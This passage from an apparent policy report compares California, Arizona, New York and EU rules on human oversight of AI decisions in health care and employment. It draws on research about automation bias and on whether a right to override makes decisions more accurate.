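Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have limited AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supporting tasks and required patients' informed consent before AI recorded or screened them. Licensed professionals would have had to review and approve any diagnosis, treatment plan or other therapeutic decision that AI produced, whereas AB 1979 protects only the ability to review. A therapist could still have approved a plan after a glance, but skipping the review would have been a clear violation. Newsom said the bill's definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools.

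Two other bills he signed fill some of the gaps. SB 503, which takes effect on the same day as AB 1979, requires developers of clinical AI to give hospitals documents describing a tool's intended use, training data, performance and foreseeable risks. Hospitals must monitor the tool for biased effects. Because the documents go to the hospital, a nurse benefits only if someone tells her what she needs to know, such as which patients the tool works poorly for.

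SB 947 applies to employers generally from July 2027. An employer can't discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a human must support the decision with other evidence, such as a personnel file or examples of the person's work. This demands more than a right to override, because the manager has to look at something the software didn't produce. Allegheny's call screeners and Urbanside's chest radiologists used such evidence to catch errors. But a manager who has already decided to agree with the software can search the file for support, so the rule works best if she must also record contrary evidence.

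*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. Newsom vetoed the other two, which both concerned health care, and the head of the state's labour federation said afterwards that the work on human oversight in health care was unfinished.

### Insurance denials in Arizona and a nurses' contract in New York

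Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and in force since mid-2026, covers the insurers that AB 1979 leaves out. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually and exercise independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including software.

The Arizona law specifies who must judge and requires that person to judge each case individually, which makes batch approval much harder to defend than in California. But it sets no minimum time either, and a director who skims a file and agrees with the software could say that she relied on both the file and the software. The law also applies only to refusals. This protects patients from wrongful denials and gives insurers a financial reason to refuse less often, because each refusal takes a physician's time.

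Arizona's rule would have changed little at NaviHealth, where physicians already issued the denials and the length-of-stay target put pressure on the coordinators below them. Federal law also largely prevents states from regulating coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage plans.

A union contract can change conditions inside a workplace more easily than a law can. Nurses at several large private hospitals in New York City went on strike in January 2026, and the agreements that ended the strike included safeguards on AI. A contract covers only the hospitals that sign it, but a nurse who thinks her hospital has broken it can usually file a grievance and have an arbitrator decide, without waiting for a state agency to act. The union can also bargain over staffing in the same negotiations, and staffing largely determines how long a nurse can spend on each alert.

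To provide the same protection as AB 2575, a union contract would have to protect nurses from discipline for overriding an individual recommendation. A promise to consult the union before introducing new software gives nurses a say in which tools they use, but it doesn't help a nurse who rejects an alert and later has to explain her decision to a manager.

### Europe's division of duties

The European Union's AI Act splits responsibility between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.

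Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

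"Support" could include enough time, and "authority" could include freedom from punishment for overriding a recommendation, but the Act specifies neither. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The cases in the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper show that such rules rest on assumptions that can fail in practice. One is that a person with authority to change a decision will use it, even under the pressures Poland's employment advisers faced. Another is that people who can recognise a mistake will act on it, even with targets like Robodebt's. A third is that a human signature means a person judged the case.

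Article 26 would help the Polish advisers if regulators interpret "support" broadly. It would do less about Robodebt's targets, because an employer can hire competent people, train them, give them formal authority and still pay them for speed.

### Evidence against relying on a right to override

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, since an agency can answer criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision.

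Green sorts the policies into those that restrict decisions made solely by software, those that preserve human discretion, and those that require meaningful human involvement. The April draft of AB 1979 banned decisions based solely on AI and required professionals to exercise their judgment, but the signed law only preserves their discretion. According to Green, preserving discretion is weak protection because it depends entirely on how people use it.

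About nine in ten bail judges did worse than their tool at the same release rate, which supports his view. The Colorado child-welfare findings don't support it, because the teams there probably made better decisions with a score than the software would have made alone. So human oversight can work, but a legislature can't assume that it will.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. Green was writing about governments, but a hospital could test its own nurses and physicians with a tool before relying on them to catch the tool's mistakes. The obvious drawback is cost, particularly for a small clinic that uses dozens of tools.

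*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, 2024) suggests that a right to override can make decisions less accurate. In an online prediction task, 292 participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. Participants preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and the right to adjust increased that preference by seven percentage points. Those who could adjust recommendations followed the algorithm's more closely than the person's. They were also less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate, so their involvement reduced accuracy.

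The right to adjust therefore made the algorithm more attractive without making people good at correcting it. If hospitals respond in the same way, AB 1979 could encourage them to buy more clinical AI because a professional can always reject its recommendations. The comparison is limited because the participants were doing an online task, without patients to examine or licences to lose. A nurse at a bedside may know things that the software doesn't, but AB 1979 doesn't require that nurses have time to gather that information.

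### What each rule secures and how to check it

The table compares these rules using the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. It shows which condition each rule mainly supports and what evidence an inspector, union or court could ask for.

| Rule | Condition it mainly secures | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 (California) | Power to change the outcome, and self-control if "ability" includes time | Overrides that took effect, and workloads that leave time to read the record |
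| SB 503 (California) | Access to information | Proof that the tool's known weaknesses reached the staff who use it |
| SB 947 (California) | Access to information | Evidence in the file that didn't come from the software |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Self-control, by reducing fear of punishment | Discipline and pay records of staff who override often, compared with those of their colleagues |
| SB 903 (vetoed) | Power to change the outcome | Records of what the therapist read and changed before approving |
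| HB 2175 (Arizona) | Power to change the outcome | A separate record of each review, with the director's own reasons |
| New York nurses' contract | Self-control, if it protects overrides from discipline | Grievances about AI and how arbitrators decided them |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Access to information and power to change the outcome | Tests in which ordinary users find the tool's limits and reverse its output |
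| AI Act, Article 26 | Power, information and, through "support", self-control | Training records, staffing levels and logs of how long reviews take |

None of these laws expressly bans a target or bonus for agreeing with the software. Such a target can undermine the other protections even if no one is punished for a particular override. A California regulator could decide that a hospital with a target like NaviHealth's had failed to take reasonable steps, and a legislature could remove any doubt by adding a sentence that says so.

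Much of the evidence in the last column concerns paperwork and whether reviewers had the opportunity to use their judgment. Software logs can show that a physician approved 40 recommendations in two minutes, but a long review isn't necessarily careful, and a minimum review time would teach people to leave files open. Planting errors would test more directly whether reviewers catch mistakes. A hospital could offer the results to a licensing board as proof that its steps were reasonable, though neither AB 1979 nor the AI Act expressly requires such a test.
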